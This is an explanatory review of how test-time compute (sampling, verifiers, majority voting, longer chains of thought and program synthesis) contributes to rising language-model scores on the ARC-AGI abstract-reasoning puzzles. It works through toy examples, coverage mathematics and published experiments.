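# Test-time compute and the gains on abstract reasoning benchmarks: more search or new reasoning?

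## The puzzles, the two ways of spending compute, and the question

ARC-AGI is a series of puzzle tests for artificial intelligence. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The AI researcher François Chollet published the first version in 2019 as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now maintains the series and runs a yearly contest on it.

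For about five years, large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, did very badly on these puzzles even as they got much bigger. Their scores began to rise sharply when developers let them use much more computation on each question, which the field calls test-time compute. In *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, a survey of 82 approaches to the puzzles, Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues (2026) credit the change to "a paradigm shift away from massive pre-training and toward test-time compute". They also ask whether the field is closing a gap in reasoning or only masking it with scale. Scores alone can't answer that, because a system can get more puzzles right either by reasoning better or by trying more answers.

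### A puzzle in the ARC-AGI-1 format

Below is an invented puzzle, smaller than most real ones. Each digit stands for a colour, and 0 stands for an empty cell.

```
Example 1         Example 2         Example 3         Test
in      out       in      out       in      out       in      out

3 0 3   3 0 3     0 4 4   0 4 4     8 0 1   8 0 0     3 0 7
0 7 0   0 0 0     6 0 0   0 0 0     8 0 0   8 0 0     0 7 0     ?
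0 3 0   0 3 0     0 6 4   0 0 4     1 8 0   0 8 0     3 7 0
```

The most common colour stays and the other one disappears, so the answer for the test grid is 0 0 7 on the top row and 0 7 0 on each of the next two rows.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1 & ARC-AGI-2 Guide* describes each task as a file of number lists that represent coloured grids. A task has two to ten worked examples (typically three) and one to three test inputs (typically one). Grids go up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The solver has to produce the whole output grid, including its height and width, and gets no credit if any cell is wrong. The current rules allow two attempts per test input. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), which introduced the format, allowed three.

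The spare attempt matters because a few examples don't always determine a single rule. In the toy puzzle, someone might guess that the colour with the smaller number survives. Examples 1 and 2 fit that guess, but example 3 rules it out, since the 8s survive and the 1s are removed. Another wrong rule, keeping whichever colour comes first when reading from the top left, fits all three examples but wrongly keeps the 3s in the test grid. A careful designer would add a fourth example to exclude it, but without one a solver could still use one attempt on each rule. If the top-left cell of the test grid had been a 7, the wrong rule would have produced the right grid and earned full credit, because exact-match scoring checks only the answer.

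### What Chollet wanted to measure

In 2019, Chollet criticised benchmarks that reward skill at a fixed task. He argued that a developer can produce such skill with enough data or built-in knowledge, so a high score reveals little about how the system handles new tasks. He proposed defining intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. This definition accounts for what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much practice it has had (its experience) and how far the new tasks lie from that practice (their generalisation difficulty).

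The format follows from the definition. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old tasks should not help. Each task gives only a handful of examples, far fewer than machine learning normally needs. The tasks draw only on what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the ideas children have by about the age of four: objects hold together and persist, small numbers of things can be counted, and shapes have insides and outsides. They don't require language or facts about the world. Chollet also wanted the test puzzles to be new to both the developers and the machine, because a programmer who knows the test can build the answers into the program.

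People find ARC-AGI-1 fairly easy, though scores vary with who is tested. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024) reports that two testers scored 97% and 98% on the original private tasks. Vahdati and colleagues cite a New York University study in which the average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation tasks. So "human level" on this test could mean anything from the high seventies to the high nineties.

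Both versions of the benchmark come in four sets.

| Set | ARC-AGI-1 tasks | ARC-AGI-2 tasks | Who sees the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training | 400 | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 400 | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 100 | 120 | Outside models under test |
| Private | 100 | 120 | Only programs that run offline in the contest |

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' servers, so testing one means sending the puzzles to those servers. Even the private set leaks a little, because each score an entrant receives reveals something about the hidden puzzles. The contests held from 2020 to 2024 all reused the same 100 private tasks, and Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025), in *ARC-AGI-2*, estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them.

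### The harder version

ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with the same grid format and scoring. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* page, the designers first removed the evaluation tasks that entrants in the 2020 contest had solved, mostly by brute-force search. Then they wrote new tasks that combine ideas. Some tasks apply several interacting rules at once. Others need many steps, each of which depends on the result of the previous one. In others, a detail of the grid determines how the rule applies, or a shape is a symbol whose meaning the solver has to infer from the examples.

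Two added rules would make the toy puzzle harder in the same way. The colour of a marker cell in one corner could decide whether the most common or the least common colour stays, and a strip along one edge could show which colour each colour turns into. Each rule is simple, but a solver has to find both together, because a theory with only one of them right fits none of the examples.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), a paper about a later version made up of interactive games, puts the average human time at about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 task and about 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 task. The second number looks high, since Chollet and colleagues give an average of 2.7 minutes (162 seconds) in the 2025 paper, which covers a study of 407 members of the public. Each task in the final evaluation sets was tried by two to ten people, and at least two of them solved it.

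### Paying once and paying every time

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training. Developers have it predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text and other data, and they adjust its internal numbers, the weights, to make the predictions better. The result is a base model. Pre-training is hugely expensive, but the developer pays for it once. If training costs T and answering one question costs c, then N questions cost T + Nc in total, and for a popular model the training bill per question, T/N, becomes tiny. Until 2024 developers got better models mostly by raising T. (A bigger model also costs more per token, so c crept up too.)

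There are several ways to use test-time compute to raise c deliberately. In the toy puzzle, a base model that goes straight to the answer writes nine digits one after another, with a fixed amount of computation for each, and has no space to work out the rule first. With a chain of thought, the model first writes intermediate text in which it counts the 3s, counts the 7s, proposes a rule, and tries the rule on example 2. Each extra token adds computation, and the model can read back what it wrote.

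Developers make a reasoning model by training a language model further to write long chains of thought. They mostly use reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that end in a right answer. Many reasoning models have a setting, called reasoning effort, that controls how much they think. The amount of thinking varies widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes one ARC-AGI-1 task on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version that thinks for longer, used 138,000.

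Another way to use more compute is to run the model on the same puzzle many times, which is called sampling. Models pick their tokens partly at random, so a hundred runs give a range of answers. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is right. It is useful only if the system can tell which sample that is. Search means generating several candidates and choosing among them by some test, and the verifier is whatever does the testing.

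ARC puzzles have a built-in verifier, because a proposed rule has to reproduce the worked examples. Many systems therefore have the model write its rule as a short computer program, an approach called program synthesis. The system runs each program on the examples and discards those that fail. "Keep the smaller-numbered colour" fails on example 3, but "keep the first colour" passes every example, so the verifier is useful but imperfect. In a refinement loop, the system also repeatedly sends the errors back to the model and asks for a better program.

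Test-time training goes further and changes the model's weights for each puzzle. The system trains briefly on the worked examples, usually along with copies that it has rotated, mirrored or recoloured. These copies can eliminate wrong rules. When example 3 is mirrored left to right, its first filled cell becomes a 1, but the 8s are still kept, so "keep the first colour" no longer fits. This method assumes that the correct rule still holds after mirroring, which is true here but false for, say, a rule that pushes everything to the left.

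All this machinery is part of a harness, the software around a model that sets its prompts, memory, tools and number of attempts. A score therefore depends on the harness as well as the model. Chollet and colleagues noted in their report on the 2024 contest that any method that relies on search can score higher with more compute, so its score can be interpreted only alongside the budget used.

### From near zero to near saturation

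*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (ARC Prize, 2024) reports that on ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and its GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. Those two scores come from different task sets, but on the public evaluation set alone the rise was still only from 0% to 9%. Over roughly the same period, developers scaled up base models by a factor of more than 10,000, according to the ARC-AGI-2 paper by Chollet and colleagues. Reasoning models followed, and the ARC-AGI-1 score rose by more than 90 points in the next two and a half years. OpenAI's o3 passed 75% in December 2024, and by November 2026 ARC Prize's *Results* page listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at 98.5%. The same page listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

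### Four explanations

The models of 2026 differ from GPT-4o in their pre-training, later training and training data, as well as in how much compute they use at test time. The record is therefore not a controlled experiment on test-time compute. There are four possible explanations for the gains, and each leads to different expectations.

The deflationary account is that the base model already had the ability. It gives the right rule a small probability, and test-time compute provides more samples and a way to choose among them. If this is the main cause of the gain, sampling a base model enough times should produce correct answers to most of the puzzles that a reasoning model solves. Adding samples without changing the weights should reproduce much of the gain. The gain should shrink wherever there is no good verifier, and puzzles that the base model never gets right should stay unsolved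 however long the search runs.

If further training instead taught models to reason in ways that base models can't, reasoning models should solve puzzles that their base models miss at any practical number of samples. The improvement should also extend to puzzles that look nothing like ARC, and a model should be able to do more with a rule than fill in one grid. *PotARCin* (2026) studies whether a rule that a model infers from the examples works as a reusable skill in closely related tasks. Someone who has understood the toy puzzle can apply its rule to a grid of 400 cells, spot a faulty answer, or make up a fourth example, while a solver that relied on "keep the first colour" will eventually make a mistake.

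These two accounts are harder to separate than they sound. In ARC Prize's post on o3, Chollet described ordinary language models as stores of small programs, which a prompt fetches and runs. He described o3 as searching through possible chains of thought to recombine those programs into something new. He called the result a genuine breakthrough, while granting that o3's inner workings were a matter of speculation. Anyone who counts guided recombination of familiar pieces as reasoning would say that such a system both searches and reasons. Researchers can test the narrower question of whether the trained model reaches answers that its base model does not reach when given the same verifier and a large compute budget.

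The third explanation is practice. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that frontier models have, by accident or design, trained on large numbers of ARC-like puzzles. It describes how a developer could have a model invent new tasks and solve them, keep the solutions that a verifier confirms, train the model on the reasoning behind them, and repeat the process for up to millions of tasks. A "new" puzzle would then be similar to many that the model has already practised. The design of ARC-AGI-2 may make this practice more effective, since the designers made its public and private evaluation sets statistically alike so that scores would be comparable. If practice is the main cause, scores should fall when a puzzle's surface changes but its logic stays the same, for instance when letters replace the usual digits. Scores should also be higher on ARC than on equally hard puzzles that nobody trained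 on. Each new version of the test should lower scores for a while. And models should need less thinking per puzzle over time, because practice replaces working things out.

Better pre-trained models are the remaining candidate explanation for the gains. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the base models of March 2026 still performed poorly on ARC-AGI-1, so newer base models don't seem able to solve the puzzles on their own. A more plausible explanation is that pre-training supplies the knowledge that reasoning then uses. Chollet and colleagues lean toward this view in the report on the 2025 contest, where they argue that reasoning systems do reliably well only if the pre-training data covers the domain and the task gives checkable feedback. If this is right, the same harness with the same token budget should score higher with a newer base model, search should add little to a weak one, and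 systems with no pre-training should solve almost none of the puzzles.

The gains can have more than one cause. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, credits the high scores of a 2026 contest entry to many complementary choices in design, inference and training. Causes can also multiply each other's effects, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. For example, if a model finds the right rule for each puzzle in a set once in 1,000 tries, it will solve about 10% of them given a hundred tries at each and a perfect verifier. If better pre-training, or practice on similar puzzles, raised that rate to one in 100, the model would solve 1% with a single try and about 63% with a hundred. Search alone would raise the score from 0.1% to about 10%, and the better model alone would raise it to 1%, so most of the rise to 63% requires both.

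## What sampling and longer reasoning can achieve in theory

Search can raise the chance of solving a puzzle simply by giving a model more tries. Suppose the tries are independent and each succeeds with probability p. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Coverage is zero for every k if p = 0, but if p = 0.01, it rises from 63% at k = 100 to over 99.99% at k = 1,000.

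Exact zeros are rare, though, because language models normally give every possible token some probability, so almost any answer will turn up eventually. Typing random digits would solve the toy puzzle's 3 by 3 grid about once in a billion tries. Nobody would call that an ability, and a thousand tries would have about a one-in-a-million chance of success. Sampling helps in practice only if p is big enough for a realistic number of tries. Small values of p are also hard to measure, since a puzzle with p = 0.003 has about a 5% chance of remaining unsolved after 1,000 tries.

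### Why average coverage follows a power law

On a single problem, the chance of failure shrinks exponentially as the number of samples, k, grows. Across a benchmark, the share of unsolved problems often falls much more slowly, following a power law in which each tenfold increase in k cuts it by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) explains how both can be true.

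If every problem on a benchmark has a probability p = 0.5 of being solved on each independent try, nine tries leave 0.2% of the problems unsolved, and 99 tries leave essentially none. If p is instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average is still 0.5, but the average failure rate after k tries is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). Nine tries then leave 10% unsolved, 99 tries leave 1%, and 999 tries leave 0.1%.

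The hard problems cause the slowdown. After k tries, the model has probably solved most problems whose chance of success per try, p, is well above 1/k, and few of those with p well below it. The unsolved share is therefore roughly the share of problems with p below 1/k. If the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), that share shrinks like k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, average coverage follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the difficulty distribution has this shape near zero. A small b means there are many very hard problems. With b = 0.3, halving the unsolved share takes about ten times as many samples.

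Uneven difficulty lowers coverage substantially in practice. On a sample of 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, has an average solve rate of 27% per try. If all the problems were equally hard for it, coverage after ten tries would be 96%. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, calculated only 61% from the model's actual solve rates, because it almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a different model may not help much either, since Llama's solve rates on these problems have a correlation of 0.80 with those of Google's Gemma-7B.

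So a score that climbs smoothly with compute is not evidence of better reasoning. In these examples, the thousandth try is as likely to succeed as the first, and the curve is smooth because the problems vary in difficulty. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that benchmark designers include this range of difficulty on purpose, and that researchers are more likely to notice and report a neat power law than a messy curve.

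### Choosing among rules that fit

An ARC solver also has to choose the right answer from its samples. Suppose each sample has probability p of being a correct rule and probability f of being a wrong rule that still reproduces every worked example. The verifier rejects all other rules. If the solver then picks a surviving rule at random, the pick is correct with probability p/(p + f), no matter how many samples it drew, because extra samples add right and wrong survivors in the same proportion.

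All k samples may also be rejected. Iyengar derived an exact formula that accounts for this. In the notation used here, the chance of success is p/(p + f) × (1 − (1 − p − f)^k). The table gives its values for p = 0.01 and f = 0.02.

| Samples | Coverage | A randomly chosen fitting rule is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.7% |
| 1,000 | over 99.99% | 33.3% |

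The flawed verifier hardly matters at ten samples, but at a thousand it makes the solver miss two thirds of the puzzles. Beyond that, more samples don't help, while a better verifier or a better model would help a lot. Halving f, for example, would raise the limit from 33% to 50%. ARC-AGI's scoring rules also raise the limit somewhat. They score only the grid, so f should exclude wrong rules that happen to produce the right one. They also allow two attempts, and two random picks would include a correct rule about 56% of the time.

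Running the same check again doesn't help, because a program that passes the examples once will pass them every time. Asking another model to judge the candidates helps less than it might seem, because judges tend to accept the same wrong answers. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark fooled at least six of eight AI judges. New evidence, such as an additional worked example, is far more useful.

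Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, studied the same problem in programming. They had models of different strengths write many solutions to short coding tasks, used each benchmark's original tests as the verifier, and then checked the passing programs against a much larger set of hidden tests. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program turned decimals into whole numbers but passed because the original tests contained no decimals. "Keep the first colour" fits the toy puzzle's examples for much the same reason.

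Weaker models wrote more of these false positives. For some, even passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked answer from GPT-4o, a gap that no amount of sampling can close. This matters for the explanation based on better pre-trained models, because a better model may both raise p and lower f, leaving more right answers for search to find and fewer wrong ones that could be mistaken for them.

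Stroebl and colleagues also found that the best number of samples was often below ten when wrong answers carried a penalty, as shipping buggy code might for a company. As the number of samples grows, the problems still unsolved are mostly hard ones, where a program that passes is more likely to be a false positive. ARC-AGI doesn't penalize wrong grids, so if the answer is chosen at random from the programs that pass, more samples never lower the expected score, though they eventually stop raising it.

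### When a majority vote goes wrong

A system without a verifier can run the model many times and submit the most common answer. With enough runs, this majority vote returns whichever answer the model is most likely to give. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) proves that if there are A possible answers and the most likely one leads the runner-up by a margin m, a vote over k runs returns the most likely answer with probability at least 1 − (A − 1)e^(−km²/2). With ten possible answers and a margin of 10 percentage points, 1,000 runs guarantee a probability of about 94%. Halving the margin quadruples the number of runs needed for the same guarantee.

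The most likely answer may be wrong. Suppose that on the toy puzzle 30% of runs find the correct rule, 40% keep the first colour, and the rest make scattered mistakes. Ten runs include the correct grid at least once 97% of the time, but the system becomes more likely to submit the wrong grid as it counts more runs. ARC allows a second attempt, which would be correct here because the correct grid comes second in the vote. Mistakes do much less harm when they are spread out. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears only 20% of the time still wins if all the wrong answers differ from one another.

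Voting can also do better than the model's single most likely chain of thought. It adds up all the chains that end in the same answer, as the proof in *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) makes explicit. The most likely chain might lead to a mistake while dozens of less likely ones lead to the right grid. Voting then recovers the answer that already had the highest total probability under the model.

On a benchmark of mixed difficulty, more votes can first raise the score and then lower it. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and the model is right 80% of the time on 60% of the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. A single run scores 66% on average. Eleven votes score 74%, because the easier questions improve faster than the harder ones get worse. By 101 votes the score is back to 66%, and with still more votes it approaches 60%, as the model gets every hard question wrong. *Are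 More LM Calls All You Need?* (Chen, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found this kind of rise and fall when voting over GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions.

Voting works better after a verifier has removed the worst candidates. In the earlier example, with p = 0.01 and f = 0.02, a random pick from the remaining candidates is right a third of the time. If the wrong rules produce 20 different test grids, each equally common, the correct grid gets ten times as many votes as any wrong one and wins nearly every time once there are enough samples. If they all produce the same wrong grid, the correct one loses two to one. The limit p/(p + f) therefore applies only to random choice, and a solver that uses voting can beat it when its mistakes are varied. Natural misreadings of a puzzle that many samples share are harder to remove this way.

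### What a longer chain adds

So far we have assumed that each try has a fixed chance of success and ignored how the model produces its answer. A chain of thought changes how the model produces that answer.

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks that pass their input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens at once, but it can use only what earlier layers have computed. A model with 50 layers therefore has 50 rounds of computation before it writes its next token, whether the problem is short or long. (On an ARC puzzle, a model that answers directly has to commit to the first cell after a single pass.)

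Some problems need more rounds as they get longer. Imagine five cards in the order A B C D E and three shuffles:

```
Start                       A B C D E
Move the last card first    E A B C D
Swap the first two cards    A E B C D
Reverse the order           D C B E A
```

The order of the shuffles matters. Swapping the first two cards before moving the last one would give D C A B E. A model that writes down each row only has to apply one shuffle at a time, however long the list is, while a model that answers at once has to fit the whole calculation into its layers. It could combine neighbouring shuffles in pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, which takes about ten rounds for a thousand shuffles. The number of rounds still grows with the list, but the number of layers is fixed.

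In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on long lists of shuffles like these. The models solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one they mostly got about 20%, no better than guessing one of five positions. As a control, some models had the intermediate results as training targets but could not write them down and read them back. These models did not solve the task well either, which suggests that the gain came from computing in steps and not just from richer training data.

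*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) examines which yes-or-no problems some transformer could solve, depending on how the length of its chain of thought grows with the input length n.

| Length of the chain | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| No chain | Only problems in TC⁰: those that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve |
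| About log n tokens | At most, problems that need very little memory |
| About n tokens | Anything a machine with a fixed number of internal states can track, including the card shuffles |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly P: the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

These results assume that the model's numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text. For the results about what chains can do, Merrill and Sabharwal also used an idealised form of attention (the mechanism by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens) and slightly changed how the network masks and rescales its inputs. The claim that a long chain does strictly more also depends on unproved conjectures. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in their survey, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that nobody knows whether TC⁰ is smaller than P.

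Li and colleagues avoided relying on the conjectures by holding precision fixed, as real hardware does. Without a chain, such a transformer can't tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s. With T steps of chain, it can carry out any calculation made of T simple logical operations. At each step of their construction, the model looks up two earlier results, combines them, and writes the new result as the next token, so later steps can use it. The construction needs a different network for each input length.

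Writing more tokens helps little unless they contain useful information. Li and colleagues use their theory to explain an earlier experiment in which a model that wrote only a row of dots, as long as a real solution, did no better than one that answered directly.

### Where search and reasoning overlap

Replacing the chain with parallel samples would still take a lot of computation. There are 120 ways to order five cards, so 1,000 random guesses will include the right order 99.98% of the time, even if the model computes none of the shuffles. But a verifier would have to do the shuffles itself to recognise the right guess. Sampling reveals answers that the model can already produce, by luck or skill, while a long chain can compute an answer that no single pass could reliably reach.

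With enough samples, however, search can imitate a chain of reasoning, which Li and colleagues use in one of their proofs. If each step of a chain writes a 0 or a 1, a parallel machine can try every possible chain at once and keep the one in which every step is consistent with the steps before it. That takes 2^T branches for T steps, or about a million for 20 steps and about 10^30 for 100. Very short chains therefore add little in theory, while long ones are hard to replace with search.

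Real systems usually combine longer reasoning with sampling. Suppose that a puzzle takes 50 dependent steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, with no chance to fix mistakes. A full chain succeeds with probability 0.95^50, or about 8%, whereas p would be almost zero without the chain. If the model samples 50 such chains, at least one succeeds about 98% of the time, but the system needs a verifier to identify it.

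A model can also search within a single chain of thought by proposing a rule, checking it against the examples, finding the error and trying another. Later guesses can then use what earlier ones revealed, which parallel samples can't do. A refinement loop runs the same process from outside the model. The coverage formula doesn't apply in either case, because p changes from one try to the next.

Program synthesis also makes it harder to separate search from new reasoning. A model can write a short loop that moves a coloured square until it hits a wall, and an ordinary computer can then run the loop for a thousand steps, so the model only has to find the program. It seems odd to call this pure search just because the steps were run outside the network.

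### What the theorems leave open about trained models

The theorems about chains of thought show that some transformer with the best possible weights could carry out a long calculation, but not that training will find those weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking these results to real trained models a central challenge for the field.

The limits on models without a chain of thought are also hard to apply to a particular puzzle. They describe what happens as inputs grow without bound, but ARC grids are at most 30 by 30. A big enough network could in principle solve every puzzle of that size in one pass, if only by storing the answers. The theorems assume that the rule is already known, as in "apply these shuffles". Much of the difficulty in ARC is finding the rule, and no theorem about chain length gives the number of tokens this should take.

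The theorems also don't favour the view that reinforcement learning gives models a new ability to reason. A base model and the reasoning model built from it normally have the same architecture, so with equally long chains they have the same theoretical power. The base model can write long chains too, but the two models differ in how likely they are to write a good one, and therefore in their values of p and f on each puzzle. Reinforcement learning might raise p from 0.01 to 0.5, a gain that a user could have matched by sampling the base model repeatedly with a good verifier. But if p started at one in a trillion, matching the gain would have taken far too many samples to be practical. Only measurements on trained models can distinguish these cases.

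## Experiments that keep the model fixed and add search

The most direct way to measure what search contributes is to keep a trained model's weights fixed and use more computation on each problem. Several researchers did this in 2024. Some tested whether a small model with many attempts could replace a larger one on mathematics and programming problems, and others ran the experiment directly on ARC.

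### Trading model size for more tries

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested two ways of using more compute with a version of Google's PaLM 2 model on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. One was search guided by a process reward model, a second network that scores each step of a solution by how likely it is to lead to the right answer. The other was revision, in which the model reads up to four of its earlier answers and writes a new one. Prompting alone didn't produce useful revisions or reliable checking, so they first trained models for each job. The model was therefore not quite off-the-shelf, although the weights stayed fixed during the test.

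"Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters" (Snell et al., 2024) sorts problems into five levels by how often the model was right across 2,048 answers to each. Repeatedly revising one answer worked best on easy problems, probably because the first attempt was already close. Harder problems needed a mix of revisions and fresh starts. No search method made much progress on the hardest level. Picking the best method for each level gave better results than plain sampling while using as little as a quarter of the compute.

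Stronger search sometimes lowered accuracy. Beam search builds solutions step by step and keeps only the partial solutions that a reward model scores highest. It was more accurate than plain sampling on small budgets but often less accurate on large ones, and on easy problems its accuracy fell as the budget grew. Some of the solutions it favoured had high scores even though they ended in repetitive filler or were only one or two steps long. A flawed reward model is more dangerous in beam search than in plain sampling because its scores guide which solutions get built, so the search favours those it scores too highly.

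Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger, using the same total computation for both. A model with N parameters needs roughly 6N operations per token of training and 2N per token it generates. If the larger model has M times as many parameters and trains on the same data, the small model can use M + 3(M − 1)/R times the computation of a single try on each question, where R is the number of tokens the model generates over its lifetime divided by the number it trained on. With M = 14, this multiple is about 258 when R is 0.16 and about 16 when R is 22. It is smaller for a heavily used model because the computation saved on training is divided among more answers.

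With the generous budget, the small model generally did better on easy and medium problems, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest problems or when R was high. The comparison somewhat favoured the small model, since the larger one had only one try at each problem and the budget left out the compute used to estimate difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) later found that, with extra test-time compute, a model with 1 billion parameters could outscore one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the same dataset. It also found that the best method depends heavily on the model, the reward model and the difficulty of the problem.

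### Ten thousand tries

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest kind of search. They gave a model the same prompt up to 10,000 times and measured its coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

| Model and task | One try | Many tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, competitive programming | 0.02% | 7.1% after 10,000 |
| Pythia-160M, MATH problems | 0.27% | 57% after 10,000 |
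| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, bugs in real software | 15.9% | 56% after 250 |
| All Pythia models, competitive programming | 0% | 0% after 10,000 |

The software result beat the best single-try system of the time, which solved 43% of the bugs. Repeated tries could also save money. Five tries with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while one try with the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51.

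The Pythia models are an interesting case for the view that search only brings out existing abilities. With ten thousand tries, one of them went from solving almost none of the MATH problems to solving 57%, but none of them solved a single programming problem. Brown and colleagues suspect that Pythia saw less code in training. The 57% probably includes some luck, since many MATH answers are short numbers that a model can hit by accident. To check for lucky guesses, Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of thought in which Llama-3-8B had reached the right answer to a school arithmetic problem, and found the reasoning sound in over 90% of them. They didn't do the same for Pythia.

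Finding the right answer among the samples was much harder than producing it. The share of MATH problems for which Llama-3-8B produced at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the accuracy of the best method for choosing an answer without the answer key rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Software tests solve most of this selection problem in programming, and ARC's worked examples solve part of it for ARC puzzles, which made the puzzles a natural target for heavy sampling.

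### Thousands of programs per puzzle

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, tried this in June 2024 with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scored 9% on the public evaluation set when it answered directly. Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) describes a system that writes around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle. For the toy puzzle, one of them might be:

```python
def transform(grid):
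    cells = [c for row in grid for c in row if c != 0]
    keep = min(cells)
    return [[c if c == keep else 0 for c in row] for row in grid]
```

This is the smaller-number rule, which gets five of the nine cells in example 3 wrong. Greenblatt's system handles such programs in four steps:

1. It shows GPT-4o the puzzle as images and as text, along with several handwritten examples of careful reasoning. GPT-4o works out a rule in words and then writes the code.
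2. It repeats this about 5,000 times and runs every program on the worked examples.
3. It takes the 12 most promising programs, shows GPT-4o what each one actually produced, and asks for corrections. This adds about 3,000 more programs.
4. It takes a majority vote among the programs that pass every example and submits the three most popular grids.

Replacing `min(cells)` with `max(cells, key=cells.count)` would correct the toy program so that it keeps the most common colour. Replacing `min(cells)` with `cells[0]`, which keeps the first colour, would also pass every example, so feedback can lead to a wrong rule as easily as to the right one.

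The system solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, with a standard error of 5 points. Under the current limit of two attempts, it would have scored 48%. Each doubling of the number of first drafts added about 3 points. Without the corrections, the score was 37%. Greenblatt estimated that reaching 50% with more drafts alone would have taken about 100,000 programs per puzzle, so 3,000 corrections raised the score as much as roughly 95,000 extra drafts would have. The estimate extrapolates well beyond his data, but corrections would still have the advantage even if it were considerably off.

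Part of the gain came from Greenblatt's own work. He spent about six days on the system, much of it improving the prompts and finding better ways to write grids as text. He estimated that his first prompt would have needed 43,000 programs to reach 37%, which the improved prompts reached with about 5,000. GPT-4o also read large grids badly and often made off-by-one errors in its code. Many of the extra programs may have corrected these errors in cases where GPT-4o already had the right idea.

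ARC Prize later reported that Greenblatt's approach scored 43% with 2,048 programs per puzzle. That score is better evidence than the 50% because it comes from ARC Prize's leaderboard for commercial models, which uses semi-private puzzles.

### Evolving the best attempts

Greenblatt's system corrected each program once. *How I came in first on ARC-AGI-Pub using Sonnet 3.5* (Berman, 2024) describes a system that corrected programs over several generations. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write up to 500 Python functions per puzzle. It ranked them first by how many examples they reproduced exactly, then by how many cells they got right in the remaining examples. The toy program would score two exact examples and four correct cells in the third. The system used the best functions as parents and gave the model their code and errors before it wrote the next generation.

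Ranking functions by score can discard useful ideas. Suppose 30 functions solve only examples 1 and 2, and one function solves only example 3. The top ten will all fail on example 3. Berman added a second track in which each prompt combined several parent functions, chosen to cover as many examples as possible between them. The longer prompts cost more and sometimes distracted the model, so he ran both tracks side by side.

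ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) confirmed a score of 53.6% on semi-private puzzles for Berman's method, against 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own. The evolution's contribution is less clear. In Berman's test on 60 training puzzles, four generations of 50 functions solved 45 and a single batch of 200 solved 42, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the benefit in that test seems to have come from making 200 attempts.

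In *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* (2025), Berman replaced Python programs with plain-English instructions written by xAI's Grok-4, because the rules in ARC-AGI-2 often turned into long, brittle code. Other Grok-4 calls followed each set of instructions on the worked examples as if they were test inputs. The system started with 30 sets of instructions. If none worked perfectly, it revised the best five individually, and if that failed too, it combined the best into five new sets. It scored 79.6% on ARC-AGI-1 at $8.42 per task and 29.4% on ARC-AGI-2, where the best language model alone scored 16%.

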